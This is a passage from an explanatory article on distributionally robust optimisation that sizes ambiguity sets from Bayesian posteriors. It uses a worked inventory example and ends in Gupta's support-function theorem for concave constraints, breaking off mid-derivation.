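# Bayesian ambiguity sets: sizing robust decisions from a posterior

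## What an ambiguity set does and what a posterior adds

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. The decision-maker draws up a set of plausible probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, instead of optimising for just one, and picks the decision with the best worst-case result across the set. The method comes mainly from operations research, where people use it to set stock levels and choose portfolios from limited data.

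The result depends heavily on which set she chooses. She can build one from a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution over the unknown quantities after data have revised an initial judgement, the prior. Research on such sets examines whether they provide protection while giving up less performance than sets built on frequentist statistics, which judges a procedure by how it would perform over repeated samples. It also examines why they cannot protect against possibilities that the prior, or the statistical model behind it, ruled out at the start.

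### The worst-case problem

Take a shop that orders x units of a perishable product every week. Weekly demand is 20, 15 or 10 units, with unknown probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and these three numbers make up the unknown distribution P. The owner accepts running out in at most 40 per cent of weeks. An order of 15 runs out exactly when demand is 20, so for that order the requirement is θ₁ − 0.4 ≤ 0. Gupta, in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, writes every requirement of this kind as

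g(P, x) ≤ 0,

where g is some function of the distribution and the decision. A stock-out limit is his own opening example.

Suppose the shop has ten weeks of records: demand was 20 in three of them, 15 in two and 10 in five. If we use these observed frequencies in place of P, the stock-out rate for an order of 15 is 0.3, and the order passes. But ten weeks is very little data, and optimisation makes the error worse. Among many candidate decisions, the one that looks best on the estimated probabilities tends to be one that the estimation errors make look better than it is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) points out that the same effect is known in machine learning as overfitting.

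DRO replaces the single requirement with one that has to hold across the whole ambiguity set 𝒫:

max over P in 𝒫 of g(P, x) ≤ 0.

An order is now acceptable only if it respects the limit under the least favourable distribution in the set. Uncertain costs can be handled the same way. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) minimises the worst-case expected value of the standard inventory cost, which charges h for each unit left over and b for each unit short. To write this as a constraint, one minimises a number t while requiring the expected cost minus t to be at most zero for every P in the set.

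There are psychological and practical reasons to use the worst case over the ambiguity set rather than an average. Offered a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on an urn with an unknown mix, many people choose the known urn, even when the unknown one might offer better odds. Kuhn and colleagues see this ambiguity aversion as a philosophical basis for DRO. The practical reason is that a worst-case bound also holds for the true distribution whenever the set contains it, so the guarantee depends on how large the set is.

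### How far the set should reach

Many ambiguity sets are balls: every distribution within a given distance, the radius, of a central one. A common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over a finite list of outcomes it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) generally differ. The divergence is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that Q holds impossible. So if the shop's central distribution allows only demands of 10, 15 and 20, no KL ball around it, however large its radius, contains a distribution with a week of 30. A Wasserstein ball, which limits how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, behaves differently: *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*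 (2015) counts it as a key feature that the worst case there can fall on outcomes absent from the data.

*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses a typical frequentist rule in an inventory problem, setting the radius to a chi-square quantile divided by twice the number of observations N. With three scenarios (two free probabilities) and a 90 per cent level, the quantile is 4.61. The table applies the rule to the shop, assuming the observed frequencies stay at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 as N grows.

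| Weeks of records | KL radius | Worst-case stock-out rate for an order of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.012 | 0.37 |

After ten weeks the robust shop has to order 20, because 0.63 is far above the limit of 0.4. After two hundred weeks it can order 15. At the observed frequencies, an order of 20 leaves six units a week unsold on average, against two and a half for an order of 15. If the true stock-out rate is 0.3, the extra waste was unnecessary. But if the owner had set the radius to zero after ten weeks, she would have ordered 15 with no margin for the chance that three strong weeks in ten understate the real rate.

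Experiments show both failures. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018), the control cost on fresh data falls as the radius grows from zero, reaches a minimum, and then rises as the policy becomes too cautious; with 20 observations, the best radius was 0.02. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports the same pattern for several controllers and adds that nobody can compute the best radius in practice, because that requires knowing the true distribution. One can only approximate it, for instance by testing on held-out data. In Gupta's simulations, portfolios based on the raw sample alone broke their risk limit about half the time, even with a great deal of data, while some of the large frequentist sets were so restrictive that, for certain samples, the only allowed portfolio was to invest nothing.

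### From prior to posterior

An ambiguity set draws a hard line. Every distribution inside it counts fully and every distribution outside it counts for nothing. A posterior carries finer information, a weight for each possibility, and Bayes' rule supplies the weights. In the notation of Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, with prior p(θ) and data S,

p(θ | S) = f(S | θ) p(θ) / ∫ f(S | θ) p(θ) dθ.

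The factor f(S | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if θ were the true parameter. The denominator only rescales the result so that it integrates to one.

The usual prior for a list of probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to θ₁^(τ₁−1) θ₂^(τ₂−1) θ₃^(τ₃−1), with positive τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃. If all three are 1, the density is constant, so every combination of probabilities that sums to one is equally credible before seeing the data. The likelihood of the shop's three weeks at 20, two at 15 and five at 10 is proportional to θ₁³ θ₂² θ₃⁵. Multiplying by the constant prior doesn't change this form, so the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 4, 3 and 6. These are the prior parameters (1, 1, 1) plus the counts (3, 2, 5).

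Each posterior mean is a parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, which gives 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, or roughly 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. These are a little closer to one third than the raw frequencies are, because the uniform prior acts like one imagined week at each level of demand. A more concentrated prior has a larger effect. Dirichlet(10, 10, 80) acts like a hundred imagined weeks, with demand at 20 in only ten of them. With the same ten weeks of records, the expected stock-out rate would be 13/110, about 0.12. Dellaporta and colleagues warn that this combination of few observations and an overly concentrated prior can lead to decisions that are too optimistic.

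In Bayes' rule the prior is a factor of the posterior, so the posterior is zero wherever the prior is zero, however much data arrives. The parameters with positive prior probability form the prior's support, and learning only redistributes weight within it. The shop's model allows only three values of demand. If a week of 30 units is possible in reality, the model has no θ for it that the posterior could give weight to.

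What should the owner do with the posterior once she has it? She could simply average over it. The average stock-out rate for an order of 15 is 0.31, comfortably under 0.4, and so she would order 15. Yet the same posterior leaves a 23 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds 0.4. To control that chance she needs a quantile instead of a mean. The value at risk of an uncertain quantity at level 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated probability of failure, is the smallest number that the quantity stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. For a weighted sum v·θ = v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ + v₃θ₃ under the posterior it is

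VaR(v) = the smallest t such that Pr(v·θ ≤ t | S) ≥ 1 − ε.

With v = (1, 0, 0) and ε = 0.1, the posterior above gives about 0.475. An order of 15 is therefore not safe in this sense under the owner's stock-out limit of 40 per cent, though it would be under a limit of 48 per cent.

### Confidence regions and credible regions

The interval from 0 to 0.475 is a 90 per cent credible region, meaning that θ₁ lies in it with posterior probability 90 per cent, given the prior and the ten weeks of data. A 90 per cent confidence region comes from a procedure that turns any data set into a set of parameters. Whatever the true parameter is, that set contains it in at least 90 per cent of repeated samples.

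For the shop, the standard exact recipe sets the upper limit at the value of θ₁ that gives three or fewer strong weeks in ten a probability of 10 per cent. That limit is about 0.55. If the true θ₁ is 0.5 and the ten weeks are repeated many times, the exact limit is at or above 0.5 in 94.5 per cent of the repetitions. The Bayesian limit is at or above 0.5 only when at least four of the ten weeks are strong, which happens in 83 per cent of the repetitions. Because this is less than 90 per cent, the Bayesian recipe does not produce a 90 per cent confidence region.

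When the parameter is drawn at random from the prior, the Bayesian limit succeeds in exactly 90 per cent of cases on average. Its success rate is lower for some true values, such as 0.5, and higher for others, so the shortfall at 0.5 is not a mistake. A frequentist method cannot make this trade, because its guarantee has to hold at every possible true value. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on whether the prior fairly describes the parameters one is likely to meet.

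### Two guarantees for decisions

Credible and confidence regions give guarantees about parameters, but the owner cares about her order, so Gupta states his guarantees in terms of decisions. He assumes that a finite list of numbers θ determines the distribution, as it does in the shop. The constraint is then g(θ, x) ≤ 0, and the ambiguity set is a set 𝒫(S) of parameters computed from the data. The decisions this set allows, written X(𝒫(S)), are those with g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every θ in 𝒫(S).

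The *frequentist feasibility guarantee* at level ε requires that, for every true parameter θ*,

Pr( g(θ*, x) ≤ 0 for all x in X(𝒫(S)) | θ* ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability runs over data sets S that θ* might generate.

The *posterior feasibility guarantee* at level ε requires that, for the data S in hand and for every x in X(𝒫(S)),

Pr( g(θ, x) ≤ 0 | S ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability runs over the parameters θ that remain possible under the posterior.

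The frequentist guarantee treats the true parameter as fixed and the data as random, while the posterior guarantee does the reverse. The formulas also differ in where they put "all x". The frequentist probability covers all allowed decisions together, so a sample counts as a success only if every decision the set allows satisfies the constraint. The posterior guarantee applies to each allowed decision separately, and each may fail on a different 10 per cent of the parameters. This weaker condition is a large part of why a smaller set can meet the posterior guarantee.

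A confidence region always delivers the frequentist guarantee, and a credible region always delivers the posterior one, because if the true parameter lies in the set, any decision that is safe throughout the set is safe for the truth. In the shop, the posterior probability that an order of 15 respects the limit is 77 per cent. Any set that meets the posterior guarantee at ε = 0.1 must therefore rule out that order, so it must contain at least one θ with θ₁ above 0.4.

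Gupta illustrates the contrast with a manager who stocks many similar products. She knows from experience that demand for a typical product is, say, between 10 and 20 units a month, and her prior encodes this accurately. Each product has its own sales history and its own true parameter, which she never sees. She builds a set for each product from its history and bases her order on that set.

Products that share one true parameter θ* have different sales histories by chance, so her orders for them differ too. If her sets have the frequentist guarantee, she should expect to miss the stock-out limit on at most a share ε of all these products. She orders the same amount of every product with the same sales history, though their true parameters differ. If her sets have the posterior guarantee, she should expect to miss the limit on at most a share ε of all the products with that history.

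Gupta concedes that either group may be nearly empty in practice, since few products share an exact parameter or an exact history. He regards the guarantees as useful insofar as θ* or S describes a product's particular context. An advantage of the posterior guarantee is that the manager can sort her products by sales history but never by true parameter. But the share ε among products with a common history is only right if her prior is right. If she misjudged the range of products she stocks, the frequentist guarantee would still hold for each of them (provided the model itself is sound), while the posterior guarantee could fail without any sign of it in her calculations.

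### How the idea developed

Most accounts start with Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much a newsvendor should stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Sets defined by moments dominated the early work, and in 2010 Delage and Ye showed how to size one from data so that it contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. Distributions of very different shape can share a mean and a variance, so a moment set stays wide however much data there is. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues used divergence balls around a reference distribution, whose radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Gupta, in a paper submitted in 2015 and published in 2019, introduced the posterior guarantee and asked how small a set could be and still satisfy it. Shapiro and colleagues, who first circulated their method in 2021, focused more on uncertainty about the model than about the parameter.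 They put a ball around each candidate distribution, find the worst case in each ball, and average the results over the posterior. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas objected in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024, published at a machine learning conference in 2025) that this average is no longer the worst case over any one set, and proposed two single sets shaped by the posterior.

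Among later papers, *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) considers only parameter uncertainty and chooses the smallest radius that reaches a required posterior coverage. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) converts Bayesian beliefs and an attitude to ambiguity into a set that contracts as the posterior concentrates on the true model. It handles the risk of a wrong model family separately, with a KL-based correction. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) compare the two risks in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The sensitivity of expected cost to errors in the posterior disappears as learning drives the posterior variance to zero, but its sensitivity to errors in the likelihood does not.

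## Building a credible region from a model, a prior and data

The interval from 0 to 0.475 bounds only one of the shop's three probabilities. An ambiguity set has to bound all of them together, and the most direct way to get one from a posterior is to build a credible region for the whole parameter θ. This takes five steps:

1. Choose a model, which settles what θ stands for.
2. Choose a prior over θ.
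3. Compute the posterior from the data, or draw a large sample from it.
4. Choose a centre and a shape for the region.
5. Enlarge the shape until it holds a share 1 − ε of the posterior.

The assumptions enter in the first two steps. The other three are computation, though the choice of shape strongly affects how cautious the decisions are.

### What the parameter stands for

The shop's model is a list of known scenarios with unknown probabilities. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution over them. With a Dirichlet prior, updating takes only addition, as it did for the shop's posterior. The drawback is that θ gets longer with each added scenario.

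Mixture models replace the single outcomes with whole distributions. Suppose there are d known distributions, and each observation comes from the j-th of them with unknown probability θⱼ. Gupta takes an example from finance, where each component describes asset returns under one possible state of the market. The prior can again be Dirichlet, but the updating is harder, because the records show the returns and not the market state behind them. If fⱼ is the density of component j and ξᵢ is the i-th observation, the likelihood is

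f(S | θ) = ∏ᵢ (θ₁f₁(ξᵢ) + … + θ_d f_d(ξᵢ)).

Multiplying this out gives d^N terms, so in practice people sample from the posterior instead of writing it down. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter space that spends time in each part in proportion to its posterior probability. The shop's list is the special case in which each component is a single outcome.

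Parametric families such as the normal distribution are a stronger assumption. Here θ consists of a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the usual prior is the normal-inverse-Wishart, which keeps its form under updating just as the Dirichlet does. A limit on the probability that a portfolio with weights a loses more than b becomes an explicit condition on θ,

a·μ + z √(aᵀΣa) ≤ b,

where z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. The family is less compact than it looks. For 25 assets there are 25 means and 325 variances and covariances, which makes 350 unknown numbers. Gupta's framework also takes in time-series models, in which this month's demand depends on last month's, because his main results do not need independent observations.

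### How many observations a prior is worth

The shop's imagined weeks give a natural unit for the strength of any Dirichlet prior. Write τ′ᵢ for the prior parameters, τ′₀ for their sum, and nᵢ for the number of times scenario i occurred. The posterior mean is

μᵢ = (τ′ᵢ + nᵢ) / (τ′₀ + N).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, with weights in the ratio τ′₀ to N. Statisticians call the τ′ᵢ pseudo-counts.

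Gupta measures the strength of a prior in pseudo-counts. To test how much damage a wrong belief does, he uses a prior with parameters (175, 1, …, 1). A uniform prior would become this one after 174 observations, all of the first scenario. He had 300 real observations, so he describes this as having 58 per cent as much confidence in the prior as in the data.

The uniform prior counts as zero in that comparison, but its weight equals the number of scenarios. With 100 scenarios and 200 observations, it supplies a third of the posterior mean, which is a lot for a prior that people choose to add no information. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives each scenario a weight of one half and would supply a fifth.

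Pseudo-counts also make the posterior narrower. Let τ₀ = τ′₀ + N be the sum of the posterior parameters. The posterior variance of θᵢ is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)/(τ₀ + 1), and a pseudo-count of one adds as much to τ₀ as a real observation. A prior with a large τ′₀ therefore shrinks the credible region whether or not the prior is right.

### Centre, shape and radius

A posterior has many credible regions at the same level. For the shop's stock-out probability θ₁, the interval from 0 to 0.475 holds 90 per cent of the posterior. So does the interval from 0.12 to 0.53, which cuts off 5 per cent at each end. The shortest 90 per cent interval, which contains the values with the highest posterior density, lies slightly lower than this second interval because the posterior has a longer tail on the right. An owner who worries only about running out would prefer the interval starting at 0, since it gives her the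 lowest worst-case stock-out probability.

With several unknowns, the usual approach is to fix a centre and a way of measuring distance, and then look for the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, find it by sampling:

1. Draw m parameters from the posterior.
2. Take their average as the centre.
3. Compute the distance of each draw from the centre.
4. Sort the distances and take the one at position (1 − ε)m as the radius.

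They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities. Their worked example uses the same prior and counts as the shop, and its 90 per cent radius is about 0.5. Raising one probability lowers the others by the same total amount, so a radius of 0.5 lets θ₁ rise by about 0.25, from 0.31 to 0.56. That is well above 0.475, because this region covers errors in all three probabilities and in both directions.

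The method works with any model that one can sample from and any choice of distance. Petrik and Russell use 1,000 draws in their experiments and treat the sampling error as negligible. With that many draws, the region's actual posterior probability is typically within about a percentage point of the target.

Sampling also suits problems where data arrive one observation at a time. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, control a system whose physical parameters are uncertain. They use particle filtering, which keeps a set of candidate parameter values and reweights them after each measurement, and recompute the credible interval from the weighted values. The interval shrinks to a point if the posterior concentrates on the true parameter. Unlike methods that assume a normal posterior, theirs can handle one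 that is lopsided or has several peaks.

When sampling the radius is inconvenient, there is an approximate formula. Let μ and Σ now be the posterior mean and covariance of θ, and take the ellipsoid

(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) ≤ c.

If the posterior is normal and θ has r free components, the left side has the same distribution as the sum of the squares of r independent standard normal variables. This is the chi-square distribution with r degrees of freedom, so c should be its 1 − ε quantile. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, most posteriors come close to normal as data accumulate, provided that the true parameter is not on the edge of the parameter space. For a scenario list, this means that every scenario must have a positive true probability.

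For a Dirichlet posterior one of the probabilities is redundant, since they sum to one, so r = d − 1. The ellipsoid then simplifies to

Σᵢ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / μᵢ ≤ c / (τ₀ + 1),

where the Σ is now an ordinary sum. Dividing by μᵢ allows common scenarios to move further than rare ones.

### Twenty scenarios and 200 observations

Suppose a retailer distinguishes 20 scenarios for next week's demand, has 200 weeks of records and starts from a uniform prior. The posterior parameters then add up to τ₀ = 220. She tolerates ε = 0.1, so she uses the 90 per cent quantile of the chi-square distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which is 27.2. Her credible region therefore has a squared radius of 27.2/221 = 0.123.

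To see what this costs her, take a plan that loses vᵢ in scenario i. Under the estimated probabilities μᵢ, let m be the mean loss and s its standard deviation. Changes in the probabilities have to cancel out, so moving from μ to θ changes the mean loss by

Σᵢ (vᵢ − m)(θᵢ − μᵢ) ≤ s √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / μᵢ ).

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Within the region the square root is at most √0.123 ≈ 0.35, so the worst-case mean loss is m + 0.35s. If the standard deviation s is 10, the margin is 3.5, and a retailer who can accept a mean loss of at most 100 needs a plan with an estimated mean loss m of 96.5 or less.

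The distribution that produces this worst case multiplies each μᵢ by 1 + 0.35(vᵢ − m)/s. A scenario two standard deviations worse than average becomes 70 per cent more likely, and better-than-average ones become rarer to compensate.

The table varies only the number of scenarios, keeping the 200 observations, the uniform prior and the standard deviation of 10 fixed. Its last column gives the posterior standard deviation of the mean loss, 10/√(τ₀ + 1), which measures how uncertain the retailer is about the quantity she wants to limit.

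| Scenarios | Chi-square quantile | Margin over the estimated mean | Posterior standard deviation of the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 2.6 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 27.2 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 62.0 | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 117.4 | 6.2 | 0.58 |

The margin quadruples from the top row to the bottom, growing roughly with the square root of the number of scenarios. The uncertainty about the mean loss falls slightly because a uniform prior on more scenarios adds more pseudo-counts. The values in the last rows are rough. With 100 scenarios there are only two observations per scenario, so the normal approximation is poor. The formula can also imply negative probabilities if some losses are far below average, in which case the true margin is smaller.

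The margin shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. With 800 observations instead of 200, the margin for 20 scenarios would be 1.8. With the original 200 observations, a prior worth 200 observations instead of 20 would reduce the margin to 2.6, but this reduction would be justified only if the prior were sound.

The posterior by itself reduces her margin only slightly, from 3.7 to 3.5. Gupta notes that the usual frequentist set of this shape has a squared radius equal to the same chi-square quantile divided by N, which here is 27.2/200 and gives the margin of 3.7. The difference comes entirely from the pseudo-counts.

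### Regions for mixtures, chance constraints and returns

Recent work applies the procedure to models where the posterior has no convenient formula. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* builds regions for mixture weights. It approximates the posterior by a normal distribution and draws a box around the estimate, allowing every weight to move by the same amount,

δ = (largest posterior standard deviation) × z,

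where z is the 1 − ε/(2n) normal quantile and n is the number of components. Dividing by n is a Bonferroni correction: each weight gets a small share of the permitted error, so that all of them are inside the box together with probability at least 1 − ε. A decision-maker who wants protection beyond the statistical uncertainty can add a fixed amount to δ.

A box is easy to compute with, but it can add a lot to the worst-case mean loss. Suppose the retailer's 20 scenarios have equal estimated probabilities and evenly spaced losses with a standard deviation of 10. The posterior standard deviation of each probability is 0.0147 and the quantile is 2.81, so each probability may move by up to 0.041. In the worst case, the ten bad scenarios all rise by that amount and the ten good ones all fall by it, which adds about 7 to the mean loss. The ellipsoid adds only 3.5 at the same nominal level, because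 it excludes the box's corners, which combine errors that are very unlikely to occur together under the posterior. A Bonferroni correction is usually larger than necessary, and the sampling method would normally give a somewhat smaller box, although the paper presents its radius as the smallest that works.

The same paper tests estimating the components themselves from the data. The true distribution was a mixture of three heavy-tailed distributions, but the fitted components were normal, so the model was misspecified. With 500 observations, going from two components to five reduced the error of the fitted distribution from 0.22 to 0.13, and going to ten reduced it no further. The average width of the band of distributions in the set rose from 0.02 with two components to 0.08 with five and 0.16 with ten. With 50 observations, ten components gave an average width of 0.36 and fit hardly better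 than two.

A moderate number of components seems best. The two-component model had the narrowest band despite having the worst fit. The region measures uncertainty about the weights, so badly chosen components do not make it wider.

Chance constraints are requirements that must hold with at least a given probability, like the shop's stock-out limit. They are often hard to optimise over directly when outcomes are continuous. Chen, Ma and Ji (2023), in *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals*, handle them with two tolerances. The first is the probability of violation that the constraint permits under any given distribution, say 5 per cent. The second is the posterior probability that the true parameter lies outside the credible region, say 10 per cent.

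One method uses an ellipsoidal region centred on the posterior mode, the parameter with the highest posterior density. The covariance comes from the curvature of the log posterior at the mode, since a sharper peak means less uncertainty. For each direction in the space of outcomes, the method finds the worst 95 per cent quantile over all parameters in the region. It then constructs a convex set of outcomes that reaches at least that far in every direction. If the constraint function is concave in the outcome, a decision that is safe for every outcome in this set also satisfies the chance constraint for every parameter in the region. An ordinary robust constraint, which involves no probabilities, can therefore replace the chance constraint in the optimisation.

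Their formula sets the radius to the two-sided normal quantile, 1.645 at the 90 per cent level, which is correct only for a single parameter. With two parameters, an ellipse of that radius contains only 74 per cent of a normal posterior, and with 19, an ellipsoid of that radius contains almost none of it. The correct radius is the square root of the chi-square quantile, or 5.2 for 19 parameters.

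*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) uses a credible radius to size a Wasserstein ball. It models stock returns as normal and sets the credible radius to the posterior quantile of the distance between the parameter and its estimate. The ball's radius is the credible radius times a constant that bounds how far the return distribution can move when the parameter moves by one unit. The ball is centered on the fitted distribution and contains the model's true distribution with posterior probability close to 1 − ε, with a small deduction for covariance matrices at which the bound fails.

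The paper tests this on 25 large American stocks from 1996 to 2024, using 60 months of data for each decision. The portfolio earned 0.67 units of return per unit of risk, against 0.65 for a Wasserstein ball whose radius came from testing on the latest 24 of those months. The difference is well within noise, so the credible radius did as well without setting any data aside. It also needed half as much trading. Splitting the money equally among the stocks did better than both, at 0.76.

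The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but a ball that is sure to contain the distribution of 25 returns, whatever its form, would barely shrink with realistic amounts of data. The much smaller radius relies on the normal model, so the paper describes its rule as a way of calibrating the ball and not as a guarantee of coverage.

### Protection against every constraint

The argument that a credible region gives the posterior feasibility guarantee uses only the fact that θ lies in the region, so the guarantee holds for any measurable constraint g. In practice, that means any constraint one could write down. For example, the retailer could require that her stock-out rate not lie between 0.30 and 0.31, and the guarantee would still hold with the same region.

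She will never impose most of these constraints, but the region protects against violating any of them, which makes her decision more cautious. For example, the region extends just far enough in the direction of higher losses to touch her limit on the mean loss at one point. Only parameters farther in that direction would break the limit. Parameters outside the region in other directions, such as those that swap some probability between two harmless scenarios, still satisfy it, but they count towards the 10 per cent that the region excludes.

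With 20 scenarios, the margin of 3.5 is 5.2 times the posterior standard deviation of the mean loss. Under the normal approximation, the posterior probability that the true mean loss exceeds the worst case is about one in ten million, rather than the one in ten she had asked for.

Petrik and Russell found the same excess in a simulation with five possible outcomes, worth 1 to 5. They used 95 per cent credible regions to compute lower bounds on the expected value, so about 5 per cent of the bounds could have been too high, but none were across 200 simulated data sets. They attribute this to the credible region ensuring, with 95 per cent probability, that the bound holds for every possible assignment of values to outcomes at once, when it only needs to hold with 95 per cent probability for the assignment actually in use.

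Wide coverage makes a credible region a safe choice when several departments share one ambiguity set and nobody knows yet which constraints they will impose. It also covers constraints that are generally not concave in θ, such as a limit on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). But limits on means, stock-out rates and many measures of financial risk are concave in the probabilities, so a retailer who needs only those can use a considerably smaller set.

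## Building a smaller set for concave constraints

A constraint g(θ, x) ≤ 0 is concave in θ when, for each decision x, the value of g at a weighted average of two parameters is at least the same weighted average of its values at those parameters. If a decision violates such a constraint at two parameters, it also violates it at every weighted average of them. The parameters at which the decision fails therefore form a convex set, and if the decision satisfies the constraint throughout a convex ambiguity set, those parameters all lie on one side of the ambiguity set. A credible region leaves out 10 per cent of the posterior in total across all directions. For concave constraints it is enough to leave out at most 10 per cent in any one direction, and Gupta uses this to build much smaller sets.

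### Which constraints are concave

Expected values are the simplest case. If a plan loses vᵢ in scenario i, its mean loss Σ θᵢvᵢ is linear in θ, and therefore concave. Chance constraints, such as the shop's stock-out limit, are also linear in θ, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Conditional value at risk, a popular measure of financial risk, is the average loss over the worst share λ of outcomes. One can compute it as

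min over β of β + (1/λ) Σ θᵢ max(vᵢ − β, 0).

For any fixed β this expression is linear in θ, and the minimum of a collection of linear functions is concave. The same argument applies to upper limits on the variance and on the mean absolute deviation from the median.

Some constraints become concave only after rewriting. Suppose a shop chooses which products to put on the shelf, and θᵢ measures how attractive product i is compared with buying nothing. In the multinomial logit, a standard model of customer choice, expected revenue per customer is Σ rᵢθᵢ / (1 + Σ θᵢ), where rᵢ is the revenue from product i and the sums run over the products on the shelf. Requiring this ratio to be at least t is the same as requiring Σ (rᵢ − t)θᵢ ≥ t, which is linear, and therefore concave, in θ. Gupta therefore advises choosing a concave formulation when several are equally reasonable.

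The exceptions include limits on the coefficient of variation and a requirement that the stock-out rate stay between 0.2 and 0.4. Rates of 0.1 and 0.5 both violate this requirement, but their midpoint, 0.3, satisfies it.

### How far the set must reach

For a set 𝒫 of parameters and a list of weights v, the support function

h(v) = max over θ in 𝒫 of v·θ

measures how far the set reaches in the direction v. The posterior value at risk VaR(v) measures how far the posterior reaches in that direction once we ignore its top share ε. The central theorem compares the two:

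*A non-empty, closed, convex set has the posterior feasibility guarantee at level ε for every concave constraint if and only if h(v) ≥ VaR(v) for every v.*

Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, had already proved a result of this form for sets of uncertain outcomes, such as next month's demands. Gupta's version applies to the parameters of a distribution.

The "only if" half needs just one kind of constraint. Suppose the retailer must choose a number t that the weighted sum v·θ will not exceed, so the constraint is v·θ − t ≤ 0. The set allows t = h(v). If the guarantee holds, then v·θ is at most h(v) with posterior probability at least 1 − ε, so h(v) ≥ VaR(v) by the definition of value at risk.

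For the "if" half, assume that h(v) ≥ VaR(v) in every direction. Take any concave constraint and any decision x that the set allows.

1. Pick a small number s > 0 and collect all parameters with g(θ, x) ≥ s. This bad set is convex because g is concave.
2. The bad set does not overlap with 𝒫, because g(θ, x) ≤ 0 everywhere in 𝒫.
3. By the separating-hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary runs between the two sets. In other words, there are weights v and a number c such that v·θ < c throughout 𝒫 and v·θ > c throughout the bad set.
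4. Since all of 𝒫 lies below c, h(v) is at most c. The posterior probability of the bad set is therefore at most the probability that v·θ exceeds h(v).
5. Since h(v) ≥ VaR(v), that probability is at most ε.
6. Now let s shrink to zero. The probability that g(θ, x) > 0 is also at most ε.

The proof never uses the posterior probability of 𝒫. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that a set can give a guarantee at level 1 − ε without holding a share 1 − ε of the probability, though it is natural to think otherwise.

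We can picture the posterior as a round cloud of points in the plane, densest in the middle, with a disc at its centre. If a decision satisfies a concave constraint everywhere in the disc, the constraint can fail only beyond some straight line that misses the disc. So the disc is large enough once every line that touches it has at most 10 per cent of the cloud on its far side. For a normal cloud, that takes a radius of 1.28 standard deviations. A disc of this size holds only 56 per cent of the points, but the rest are scattered all the way round it, so no line that misses the disc cuts off more than 10 per cent of the cloud.

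The effect is far stronger in higher dimensions. The retailer's 20 scenarios have 19 free probabilities, and in 19 dimensions a ball with a radius of 1.28 contains fewer than one in ten million points drawn from a standard normal distribution. That ball still meets the guarantee for every concave constraint.

### When a smallest set exists

One convex set lies inside another exactly when its support function is no larger in any direction. The ideal set would therefore have h(v) = VaR(v) for every v. Support functions are convex, so such a set can exist only if the value at risk is convex in v. If it is, it is the support function of exactly one closed convex set, which lies inside every other convex set with the guarantee.

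When the value at risk is not convex, there is no smallest set. Some direction v is then a mixture of two others, v₁ and v₂, and VaR(v) is larger than the same mixture of VaR(v₁) and VaR(v₂). The half-space of all θ with v₁·θ ≤ VaR(v₁) has the guarantee by itself, since it reaches just far enough in the direction v₁ and infinitely far in directions that are not multiples of v₁. The corresponding half-space for v₂ also has the guarantee. A smallest set would have to fit inside both half-spaces, but then it could not reach as far as VaR(v) in the direction v.

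With two scenarios, the smallest set always exists for ε below one half. Suppose the shop's owner only distinguishes weeks in which an order of 15 runs out from weeks in which it doesn't. Merging the other two demand levels leaves θ₁ as the only unknown, with a beta posterior whose parameters are 4 and 9. The smallest set for ε = 0.1 runs from the 10 per cent quantile, 0.154, to the 90 per cent quantile, 0.475. It holds only 80 per cent of the posterior, which is enough because the values of θ₁ at which a concave constraint fails form an interval. If the constraint holds throughout the set, that interval must lie in a single tail, which has 10 per cent of the posterior.

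With three scenarios this can break down. Take the shop before it has any records, when every combination of the three probabilities is equally credible. For the weights (1 − γ, 1 + γ, 0), with γ close to zero, the value at risk is

√((1 − ε)(1 − γ²)).

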